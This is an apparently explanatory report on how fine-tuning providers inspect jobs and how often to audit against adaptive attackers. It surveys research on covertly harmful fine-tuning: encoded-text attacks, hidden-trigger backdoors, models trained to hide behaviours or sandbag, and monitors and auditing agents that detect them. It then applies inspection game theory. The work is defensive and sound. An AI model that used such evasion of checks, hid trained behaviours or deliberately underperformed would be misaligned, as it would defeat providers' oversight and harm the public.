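# Randomized inspection of fine-tuning jobs when attackers adapt to the checks

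## What fine-tuning services offer and how providers check jobs now

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a customer's own examples. A language model is a program that produces text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model does one customer's task better. Several large companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends the examples, the company (the provider) trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result over the internet. A fine-tuning job is one such request, together with its dataset, its base model and the resulting fine-tuned model.

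The same service can also undo the training that makes a model refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. So a provider has to find a few harmful jobs among many honest ones, using checks that cost money and sometimes flag the wrong customer. It also faces adaptive attackers, customers who want a harmful model and design the job around what they know of the checks. Arms control inspectors and airport police have faced similar problems, and game theorists have worked out a good deal about how to inspect opponents who observe the inspections.

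### From upload to deployment

Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a tutorial for the company's Foundry platform, shows how a publisher could fine-tune a model to write short abstracts of medical papers. Each training example has an instruction that sets the model's role, a user message with the full article, and the abstract the model should write. The customer uploads a file with one example per line, and ten examples are enough to start a job. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, gives the same minimum and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models.

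The customer then picks a base model and a training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual starting point, training adjusts the model's weights so that its output comes closer to the customer's example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be code or another language model. An inspector of a reinforcement job therefore has to examine the grader as well as the dataset.

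Training can take several hours, according to AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*. Afterwards the customer tests the model on examples held back from training, and the provider may run its own safety tests. In Microsoft's tutorial, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95%. It also shortened prompts from 800–1,200 tokens (word fragments) to 200–400, because the model no longer needed long instructions.

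In the last step, deployment, the model starts answering real requests, usually from the provider's servers. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download models they tuned through its pay-per-use service. A provider that keeps the weights can examine a model again later or switch it off, so a late check still has some value.

### Why safeguards give way

Microsoft has cited deliberate misuse as a reason for its checks, saying that bad actors may try to adapt powerful models for malicious ends. A customer who succeeds gets a capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests, without having to own or run the hardware. Thinking Machines is an AI company that both releases models and sells fine-tuning. Its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a test in which its researchers trained variants of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests.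 The company concluded that refusals are not a durable safeguard once people can retrain a model.

Training by honest customers can do some of the same damage. Training shifts the weights toward whatever the examples reward, and a dataset of medical abstracts contains no refusals, so nothing in it reinforces the model's habit of refusing. That habit also seems to be shallow. Thinking Machines cites research that found it concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Qi and colleagues, reports that ordinary customers' fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. A provider that finds a weakened model therefore can't conclude from that alone that the customer is an attacker.

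The confusion runs the other way too. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* describes a job in which the company taught its model to moderate internet comments, including insults, threats and explicit content, and raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. Training data for a job like that will be full of abuse, and the purpose is to keep abuse off a forum. A filter that looks only for ugly text would stop it. (Anthropic also states there that its fine-tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful outputs, which is a vendor's assurance about one model from 2024.)

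### Who sells fine-tuning in December 2026

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start jobs on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will still need monitoring after there are no new jobs to inspect.

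Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry on a later timetable. Under the schedule in force in June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027. For everyone else, training stops when the base models retire in October 2026. New customers can also fine-tune open models such as Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, according to a Microsoft overview current in May, and can apply for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5.

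Google, by contrast, has expanded its fine-tuning services. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, two days after a Gemini 4 model was released on the same platform. Between mid-September and early November, Google Cloud also added reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini models to its web console as a preview.

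Amazon offers fine-tuning through Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 among the models customers can fine-tune. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two models with public weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Amazon added the public-weight models in February, along with an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). Customers whom OpenAI turns away, presumably including the few that providers don't want, can therefore switch to Bedrock with few changes to their code.

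Thinking Machines sells Tinker, which gives customers more control than the other services do. Customers bring their own data, loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimize) and training loops, while the company hosts the weights. Thinking Machines places Tinker between ordinary access to a model and full release of the weights. The company concedes that Tinker allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the provider can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

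The value of inspecting a fine-tuning job depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Anyone can download Inkling or gpt-oss-20B and retrain it on rented machines, out of any provider's sight, so blocking a harmful job on one of these models only inconveniences the attacker. Inspection matters more for a closed model that is stronger than any public one, because an attacker whose job is blocked has no substitute. A provider short of inspectors therefore has reason to assign them to jobs on such models first.

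### The published checks

When training ends, OpenAI tests the model's behavior in 13 categories, including hate, threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, violence, and advice on how to commit illicit acts. Each category has a fixed pass threshold, which the guide does not state. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Customers can also get these details through the API, and OpenAI recommends using them to decide what to retrain.

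*Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks that Microsoft runs on fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, one before training and one after. Before training, software screens the dataset for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were at fault and asks them to fix the data and try again. After training, a second program holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is above the acceptable level, the customer cannot deploy the model, and Microsoft again tells them which categories were at fault. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft does not charge them for a job that fails either check.

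A dataset check can stop a job before training starts, but it can only predict the model's behavior from the examples. A test of the trained model observes behavior directly, but only on the prompts the tester tries. Microsoft uses both, which covers some of the gap. Both companies' model tests are still per-example checks that judge outputs one at a time and count the failures, and they can miss harm that appears only across many examples or only under conditions absent from the test. The failure messages help honest customers repair their datasets, but they also show attackers where their last attempt fell short.

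Other providers have published less about this. Google Cloud's guide to supervised fine-tuning describes no safety check of the data or the model, though Google may still run one. Thinking Machines relies at least in part on rules. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, including when customers use them through Tinker, and forbids attempts to disable or remove the models' protective measures. The policy gives the company grounds to cut off a customer who breaks it, but the company still needs a way to detect violations.

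Some providers vet customers. Microsoft (2026) requires approval before a customer can fine-tune GPT-5, and Google Cloud restricts the Gemini models it has opened for defensive security work to an approved list of customers. OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning has a similar but unintended effect, since an attacker now needs an account with a history of fine-tuning. None of these restrictions helps against an attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account.

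### Where a provider can inspect

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) sorts developers' current safeguards into five practices. Two of them, access control and monitoring, apply once a model is in service. A fine-tuning provider can use both and has further ways to check, because the customer hands over the training material and the provider does the training. It can check a job at five points.

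| Point | What the provider can examine | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Identity, account history, stated purpose | Staff time for applications; patience of new customers |
| Dataset | Training examples, or the grader in a reinforcement job | Reading time; customers' willingness to show private data |
| Training | Progress measures and intermediate versions of the model | Computing; specialists who can interpret the readings |
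| Finished model | Answers to test prompts; differences from the base model | Computing; staff time; hours of delay before launch |
| Use | Live requests and responses | Computing on every request for as long as the model runs; staff to follow up alarms |

A person can read ten examples in a minute or two, but reading 10 million, at ten seconds each, would take about 14 working years. A language model can read much faster. An auditing agent, which is a language model with tools, can also examine both the dataset and the two models and return a risk score. But the computing costs money, and small jobs bring in very little. Microsoft's prices for training start at $1.70 per million tokens. At that rate, one pass over 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each (a hypothetical length) earns 85 cents, which is less than almost any careful audit will cost.

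Providers have far less to check at the customer stage than at the use stage. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026), reports hundreds of customers for tuned versions of those two models and trillions of tokens passing through them. People could vet that many customers by hand but could not read that many tokens.

How willing customers are to wait for a check depends on when it happens. Auditing the dataset during training adds no delay for a customer who already expects to wait several hours, though the provider wastes the training if the dataset fails. An audit of the finished model can begin only when the customer expects to start using it. The provider can hold the model back until the audit ends, which annoys honest customers, or release it first, which gives an attacker some hours or days of use. Privacy also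 limits audits. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces and stores only whether the model is deployable, and AWS promises that customers' data stays inside its secure environment. Customers who chose a service for such promises may not accept a stranger reading their files.

### Terms for the rest of the problem

A check is any test of a dataset or a fine-tuned model. An audit is a costly check of a whole job by a person or an auditing agent. A check's detection rate, *d*, is the share of harmful jobs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest jobs that it flags. For example, a check that flags 8 of 10 harmful jobs and 20 of 1,000 honest jobs has *d* = 0.8 and a false positive rate of 2%. (These figures and those below are invented.) Because honest jobs far outnumber harmful ones, even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct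 ones. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the same check would flag 8 harmful jobs and about 200 honest ones, and someone would have to sort them.

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, a provider might select jobs for audit at random, so that each job has a one in five chance of being audited. This chance is called the audit probability, written *p*.

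A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. For example, a provider might have time for one audit a day, while an attacker can submit a harmful job from either of two accounts. If the provider always audits the first account, the attacker will use the second, and if the provider switches to the second, the attacker will return to the first. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose an account at random with equal probability. The attacker then has a 50% chance of being audited whichever account it uses, and the provider has a 50% chance of auditing the right account whichever one it picks, so neither gains by changing.

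Commitment means fixing an inspection policy in advance so that attackers respond to it. For example, a provider commits if it announces that it audits one job in five and keeps doing so even through months when the audits find nothing and stopping would save money. Attackers who believe the announcement have to plan around the risk of an audit, because they cannot wait for the audits to stop.

By these definitions, the checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe involve little randomness. Every job faces the same tests and thresholds, and every failed job returns the same kind of message. This is reasonable for tests that take few enough resources to run on every job. Audits that take more resources can cover only some jobs, so a provider has to decide whom to inspect, how, and how predictably.

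## What each check detects, misses and costs

A provider can divide its inspections sensibly only if it knows how often each check catches a harmful job, how often it flags a harmless one, and what it costs. Researchers have measured some of this since 2025 on jobs they built for testing, and some of the figures come from very few cases.

### Why better filters are not enough

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that a job can be harmful even when every training example and every later answer looks harmless on its own, which is a basic limit of per-example checks.

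A more accurate filter would have the same limit. If every example in a harmful dataset could have come from an honest customer, any threshold strict enough to stop the harmful job would also stop honest customers who submit similar examples. The harm lies in how the examples fit together and in what the model does after training on them. An inspector therefore has to audit the whole job, which takes more resources than filtering.

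Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation model, a standard filter for harmful text. It flagged nothing in most of them, and in one it flagged only harmless examples. But it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset that honest developers use to make models more helpful. Filters still stop attackers who don't try to hide what they are doing, and they are cheap enough to run on every job.

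### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to find what filters miss. They trained 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight of the jobs reproduced attacks from earlier research, and all eight got past the existing defenses. Some hid harmful content in encoded text, some produced models that misbehaved only when given a particular trigger, and one used training data with no visible sign of harm. The other five jobs were honest and used HelpSteer, the general instruction dataset Alpaca, a dataset on proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code for teaching. The honest jobs were also hard cases because honest fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

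The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with general instructions to investigate the job and no special training. It took as many steps as it wanted and finished with a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers gave it different combinations of six tools:

- reading individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, which a cheaper model wrote piece by piece
- sending the same prompt to the base model and the fine-tuned model
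- running a standard test of 330 harmful prompts
- running a tailored version of that test, adapted to what the agent had seen in the data
- running Python code

Each combination was tested with 20 separate audits of every model, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of honest ones. An audit flags a job if the score reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more honest ones. The table gives detection rates at thresholds where 0%, 1% and 5% of the honest audits produce a flag. The last row is for a version that uses ten audits per job.

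| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Querying the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, querying, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Reading, querying, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Reading, querying, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
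| Reading, querying, tailored test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a final one (reading and querying) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Querying the models without seeing the data is almost useless, because the agent doesn't know what to ask. Reading only the data works much better, and the agent can also use what it finds to decide how to test the model. In one audit, a harmful model gave harmful answers to 2.33% of the standard prompts and 51% of the prompts the agent had adapted to the data. The base model gave harmful answers to only 5.33% of the adapted prompts.

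With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time at a 1% false positive rate. It did worst on the job whose data showed no sign of harm.

Detection also varied with the auditing model. When limited to reading and querying, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. The researchers avoided the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider that wants to use its strongest model as an auditor may have to relax that model's safeguards. These are all 2025 models, and a newer one might well score higher.

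### How far to trust the 1% figure

With all tools, detection falls from 56.2% to 6.2% when the permitted false positive rate drops from 1% to 0%. There were 100 honest audits, so a 1% rate permits one false alarm. At that rate, the threshold is a score of 9, which 90 of the 160 harmful audits reached. One honest audit evidently scored 9 as well, so eliminating false alarms means raising the threshold to 10. Only 10 harmful audits scored that high, so excluding the one honest audit loses 80 correct detections.

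One false alarm in 100 audits is also too little data to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If the audits were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 3 to 540 false alarms for a service with 10,000 honest jobs. Even zero false alarms would leave the rate uncertain, because with a true rate of 3% there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 audits (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

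The audits were also not independent. They were 20 repeats on each of five jobs, so they are much better evidence of how the agent's scores vary on those jobs than of how it would score honest customers in general. If the study had included a sixth honest job that the agent scored 9 in all 20 audits, the false positive rate at the same threshold would have been 21 in 120, or 17.5%. The researchers also used the same audits to set the threshold and to measure the error rates, so the error rates would probably be somewhat higher on new jobs.

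Another sign of this fragility in the table is the effect of adding Python when the agent already has the tailored test and summaries. Detection rises from 4.2% to 56.2% at the 1% threshold, but by less than one percentage point at the 5% threshold. Python does help with encoded text, but a gain that large at only one threshold looks more like the effect of one or two honest audits with unusual scores. The 5% column is steadier because it rests on five false alarms instead of one. In that column, every combination that includes reading, querying and either form of the test has a detection rate between 57.6% and 60.1%.

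Egler and colleagues found that running more audits partly helps. In one version, ten agents audit the job separately, then another agent reads their reports, can investigate further, and gives the only score that counts. When the agents could only read and query, this detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. At a 5% false positive rate, the gain was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. My tentative guess is that the final agent helps because it can investigate when one audit gives a high score and the other nine give low ones.

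For planning, it is reasonable to assume that the check detects about half of the harmful jobs that have already passed cheaper checks, which were the only harmful jobs in the study. At that rate, it probably also flags a few percent of similar honest jobs, but nobody has measured the false positive rate on ordinary customers. The researchers tried and failed to lower detection by distracting the agent, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. An attacker who can resubmit after a failure has a better chance.

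### Honest jobs that look dangerous

The agent's instructions ask how dangerous the fine-tuned model is, and an honest customer's model can be dangerous too.

In one audit of the Kashmiri job, the model tried to answer requests about bombs in Kashmiri instead of refusing. Its answers were mostly gibberish, and the agent gave the job a score of 4. The teaching-code job got a 6 in one audit because the model had begun to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, which is a real defect even though the customer was honest. The protein dataset received high scores because the agent mistook it for false medical information.

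One audit of the harmful job that showed no visible sign of harm also gave a score of 6, the same as the teaching-code job. On the standard test, the model from that harmful job gave harmful answers 4.33% of the time, compared with 5.33% for its base model and 7.33% for the honest Alpaca model. A provider that used this test to choose which of the two jobs to block would therefore have blocked the honest customer.

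Egler and colleagues concede that a strong auditor can break a benign model's safeguards, so some false alarms may become more common as auditors improve. In another audit, the agent put a harmful request into a simple code and got the Alpaca model to answer it, although the base model refused.

Customers of real services complain of false alarms too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model failed the company's safety tests even though an earlier one, trained with the same dataset and settings, had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer describes a file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but accepted for GPT-3.5. The customer had run the file through OpenAI's moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged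 nothing. These accounts are one-sided and can't establish a rate of false alarms. But they suggest that an honest job can pass one month and fail the next because the provider has changed its checks, a problem the laboratory studies leave out.

### What an audit costs

An audit with reading and querying took about 24 steps and several minutes. It cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 average for a fine-tuning job in the study. The $1 covers only the weaker tools. The test sends 330 prompts to a model each time the agent runs it, and summaries cost more as the dataset grows. The ten-audit version, which adds a final audit, would cost at least $11, or about 9% of the average job, if the final audit costs as much as the others.

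At these prices, a provider could run a basic audit on every large job. But the basic audit detects only 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. A small job, like the 85-cent example in the previous section, would not cover the cost of the audit.

Someone also has to review each flag. If a review takes half an hour at $60 an hour (invented figures), each false alarm costs $30. A 5% false positive rate would then add $1.50 to the average cost of auditing an honest job, which is more than the basic audit costs. Reviewers' time may therefore limit auditing more than computing does.

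### Monitors that read a model's internal state

A provider runs the models on its own machines, so it can also examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether a prompt is harmful. They tested it on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some benign and some able to answer harmful requests in one of seven codes.

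The probe detected between 96.8% and 100% of the harmful encoded requests, depending on the code, with an average above 99%. It had not been trained on three of the codes. OpenAI's moderation filter detected none of the requests in six of the codes and 0.2% in the seventh. A Claude model told to watch for encoded messages detected between 45.8% and 100%. On the honest fine-tuned models, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

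The probe's result is nearly twice as good as the auditing agent's, but the two are not directly comparable. The probe judges single requests, mostly after a model is in service, while the agent judges whole jobs before release. The benchmark also covers only one family of harmful jobs. It has no harmless encoded requests, so a probe could score well partly by recognizing that a text is encoded. The probe generalized poorly when trained only on plain-text examples, and adding a single family of codes to its training improved it sharply.

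Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it, or on jobs of the kind Davies and colleagues describe. The eight attacks in the auditing-agent study don't include such jobs either, so neither study gives a detection rate for them.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor that needs no harmful examples. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which training changed them. It raises an alarm when a request pushes the model's internal activity along one of these directions outside the range seen so far. On models with hidden triggers, it caught 93% to 100% of the triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. After each alarm, the monitor widens its range to include the new reading, so a provider that ignores the first alarm may not get a second.

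Both monitors add little computation to each request, but they have to run for as long as the model is in service. They also start too late to prevent the release of a harmful model.

### Comparing a model before and after training

In 2026 several groups compared the base model with the fine-tuned one to judge a whole fine-tuning job. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, reduce the change in weights to a single score. They first train reference models on purely harmful, purely refusing and purely ordinary examples. Their method, TRACE, then measures whether a customer's model has moved more toward the harmful references or the others. It does not require running the model or reading the dataset, which would suit customers who want to keep their files private.

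Across four settings, on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, TRACE had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. TRACE reached 0.995 when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. On models with hidden triggers it scored 0.23, which is worse than chance, and adding reference models with triggers raised this to 0.72. TRACE apparently works best on kinds of harm for which the provider has already built references.

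Most of the work is preparation. The full method uses 16 reference models of each of the three types for every base model, though four to eight of each gave nearly the same results. Once the reference models are ready, each check is a calculation on the weights.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' internal activity on 10 to 30 prompts, after filtering out changes that reflect only writing style. On a model with half a billion weights, this gave an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. Tests of the model's outputs found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Parekh puts the false positive rate below 2.5% "by construction", because the threshold is two standard deviations above the average for honest jobs. This holds only if the scores of real honest jobs follow the same bell curve as the test ones. All the harmful data were bad medical advice,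 and the largest of the four models tested had 2 billion weights.

When Bao and colleagues compared CANARY with their own rival method, CANARY's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73. They used larger models and other kinds of data, so the drop may partly reflect how they adapted it. Still, a near-perfect score reported by a method's inventor is weak evidence to base a staffing plan on, and the same applies to TRACE until another group tests it.

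AUROC is also a poor measure of how useful a check is to a provider, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half the honest customers. In the auditing-agent study, the agent had an AUROC of 0.849 when it only read the data and 0.811 when it used the full set of tools. But with the full set, it caught more than twice as many harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate.

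### Checks that give an auditor leads

Some comparisons of the base and fine-tuned models produce clues but not a verdict. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and lists the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give the word "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text. On models with implanted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases without targeted questions. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a related method that needs only limited access to the models. It ranks tasks by how much the model's predictions have changed, then looks for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the base model's.

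*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a model to report what it has learned. A small add-on is trained using hundreds of models with known implanted behaviors, then attached to a new fine-tuned model, which is asked about unusual behavior. On nine fine-tuned models that answered harmful requests in code, one of the top five guesses was right 57.8% of the time, and the method identified seven of the nine at least once in five runs. That test included no honest jobs, so it gives no false positive rate. In a separate test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, 33.0% of responses from two models that sandbagged reported it, as did 15.8% of responses from models that did not sandbag.

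Results also depend heavily on the job. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the method's reporting rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across eight other fine-tuned models, one of which was a control with no hidden behavior.

Giving an auditing agent more such tools does not always improve it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 models trained to hide a behavior and deny it. With ordinary conversation alone, an agent identified the behavior about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this above 50%. But tools that revealed good evidence when the researchers ran them separately often failed to help the agent, which used them too little or could not tell the evidence from noise. This may partly explain why extra tools did not always help in the study by Egler and colleagues. A provider should therefore measure the detection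 rate of the complete audit, because that rate cannot be worked out from the rates of the parts.

### The checks side by side

Some of the rates below are per job and others are per request or example, so a higher rate does not always mean a better check. The ten-audit cost is an estimate based on the $1 figure.

| Check | What it reads | Detection rate | False positive rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
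| Moderation filter | Each example or request alone | 0–0.2% of harmful encoded requests | Flagged 10.75% of examples in one honest dataset | Low enough to run on everything |
| Agent, reading only (Egler and colleagues) | Training examples | 23.1% of jobs | 1% | Not given separately |
| Agent, reading and querying | Examples; both models' answers | 20.3% of jobs | 1% | About $1 |
| Agent, all tools | Whole dataset; both models' answers | 56.2% of jobs (6.2% at zero false positives) | 1%, from one false alarm | More than $1 |
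| Ten audits and a final one | Examples; both models' answers | 49.4% of jobs | 0 in the test | At least $11 |
| Probe (Youstra and colleagues) | Internal activity on each request | 96.8–100% of harmful encoded requests | At most 0.4% errors of all kinds on honest models | Little per request, for as long as the model runs |
| Weight-based monitor (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Weight changes; internal activity on each request | 93–100% of triggered requests | Under 1% | Little per request, for as long as the model runs |
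| TRACE (Bao and colleagues) | Weight changes | AUROC 0.91–1.00; 0.23 for hidden triggers | Not given | 12 to 48 reference models per base model, then little per job |
| CANARY (Parekh) | Internal activity of both models | 100% of jobs in its own test; AUROC 0.66–0.73 in another group's | Under 2.5%, by assumption | One-time preparation, then 10 to 30 prompts per job |
| Self-description (Shenoy and colleagues) | The model's account of itself | 57.8% on nine encoded jobs | Not measured on honest jobs | Hundreds of training models, then a few questions per job |

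## The basic inspection game: how often to audit, and why to commit in advance

An audit that detects about half of harmful jobs is worth using, but it costs a dollar or more, which is more than the smallest jobs bring in. How often a provider should audit depends on the number of attacks, which itself depends on how often the provider audits. Game theorists call such problems inspection games and have studied them since the early 1960s.

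*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a model of an inspector who checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may want to break. The earliest games dealt with a nuclear test ban, and later ones with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and treaties on missiles and chemical weapons. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook chapter, adds uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The reasoning also applies to a customer who has accepted a provider's terms of use.

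### Two players with two choices

The smallest version has one attacker and one provider. The attacker either submits a harmful job or doesn't, and the provider, without knowing which, either audits or doesn't. Four amounts describe what is at stake:

- *G* is what the attacker gains from a harmful model that gets through
- *F* is what the attacker loses if an audit catches the job
- *c* is the cost of an audit
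- *L* is the provider's loss from a harmful model that it misses

If the provider catches a harmful job, it loses only the cost of the audit. If there is no attack and no audit, both sides get zero. The average payoffs are as follows, where *d* is the audit's detection rate.

| | Provider audits | Provider does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker: (1 − *d*)*G* − *dF*; provider: −*c* − (1 − *d*)*L* | Attacker: *G*; provider: −*L* |
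| No attack | Attacker: 0; provider: −*c* | Attacker: 0; provider: 0 |

Suppose that *G* is $1,000, *F* is $4,000, *L* is $10,000 and *c* is $1. These figures are invented, but the value we use for *d*, 0.562, is what Egler and colleagues measured for their auditing agent with all its tools. Their $1 audit was weaker, so an audit this good would cost more, and the costs per job below would rise in proportion. With these values, an attacker loses $1,810 on average if the attack is audited and gains $1,000 if it isn't.

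If the provider never audits, the attacker attacks every time. Each attack costs the provider $10,000, and a $1 audit would save $5,620 of that on average, so the provider starts to audit. If it audits every job, the attacker stays away. The provider then spends $1 a job to find nothing and can save that money by stopping, but once it stops, attacking becomes worthwhile again.

The circle depends on the costs and the penalty. If an audit cost more than it could save (*c* greater than *dL*), the provider would never audit. If the penalty were so small that attacking was worthwhile even when every job was audited, the attacker would always attack and the provider would always audit. If audits were free, the provider could audit every job indefinitely, just as it can run a cheap filter on every job.

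### The equilibrium without commitment

In the range between these extremes, the only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. If the provider audits with probability *p*, the attacker's average gain from an attack is

*G* − *p·d*·(*G* + *F*).

The last term contains *G* as well as *F* because an attacker who is caught also does not get the model. The expression is zero when *p* = *G*/(*d*(*G* + *F*)), which is 36% in the example. At that audit rate, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away.

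The provider's side works the same way. Let *q* be the chance that a given job is harmful. An audit costs *c* and saves *q·d·L* on average, and the two are equal when *q* = *c*/(*dL*), or one job in 5,620. At that attack rate, the provider's average loss per job is the same whether or not it audits. For an unaudited job, that loss is *q·L*, which equals *c*/*d*, or $1.78.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The penalty *F* does not appear in the formula for *q*, so raising it does not change how often attacks occur. The provider responds to a higher penalty by auditing less, until attacking is as attractive as before. The provider's loss stays at $1.78.

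### The audit rate that deters

An attacker stays away if the average gain from attacking is zero or less, which requires

*p·d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*).

The left side is the chance that the provider catches a given attack. The provider can raise it by auditing more jobs or by using a better audit, and the attacker has no reason to care which. But *p* cannot exceed 1, so when *d* is 0.562, even auditing every job deters the attacker only if *F* is at least 0.78 times *G*. If *F* is four times *G*, auditing about 36% of jobs is enough.

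The next table gives the lowest audit rate that deters attackers at each of three detection rates. The lowest detection rate, 0.203, is from the $1 audit by Egler and colleagues, and the highest is hypothetical.

| Penalty relative to gain | *d* = 0.203 | *d* = 0.562 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 0.5*G* | No rate deters | No rate deters | 74% |
| *F* = *G* | No rate deters | 89% | 56% |
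| *F* = 4*G* | 99% | 36% | 22% |
| *F* = 9*G* | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| *F* = 19*G* | 25% | 9% | 6% |

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) derive a similar condition for nuclear inspections, where a plant operator obeys the rules if the sanction is large enough relative to the gain from breaking them. They call an inspection system effective if it deters violations and efficient if it deters them at the lowest cost. In the example, any audit rate above 36% is effective, and 36% is the efficient rate.

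A provider should still audit more jobs than that. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications people can estimate the payoffs only roughly, and the measured *d* is uncertain too. If the true detection rate were 0.45, the provider would need to audit 44% of jobs.

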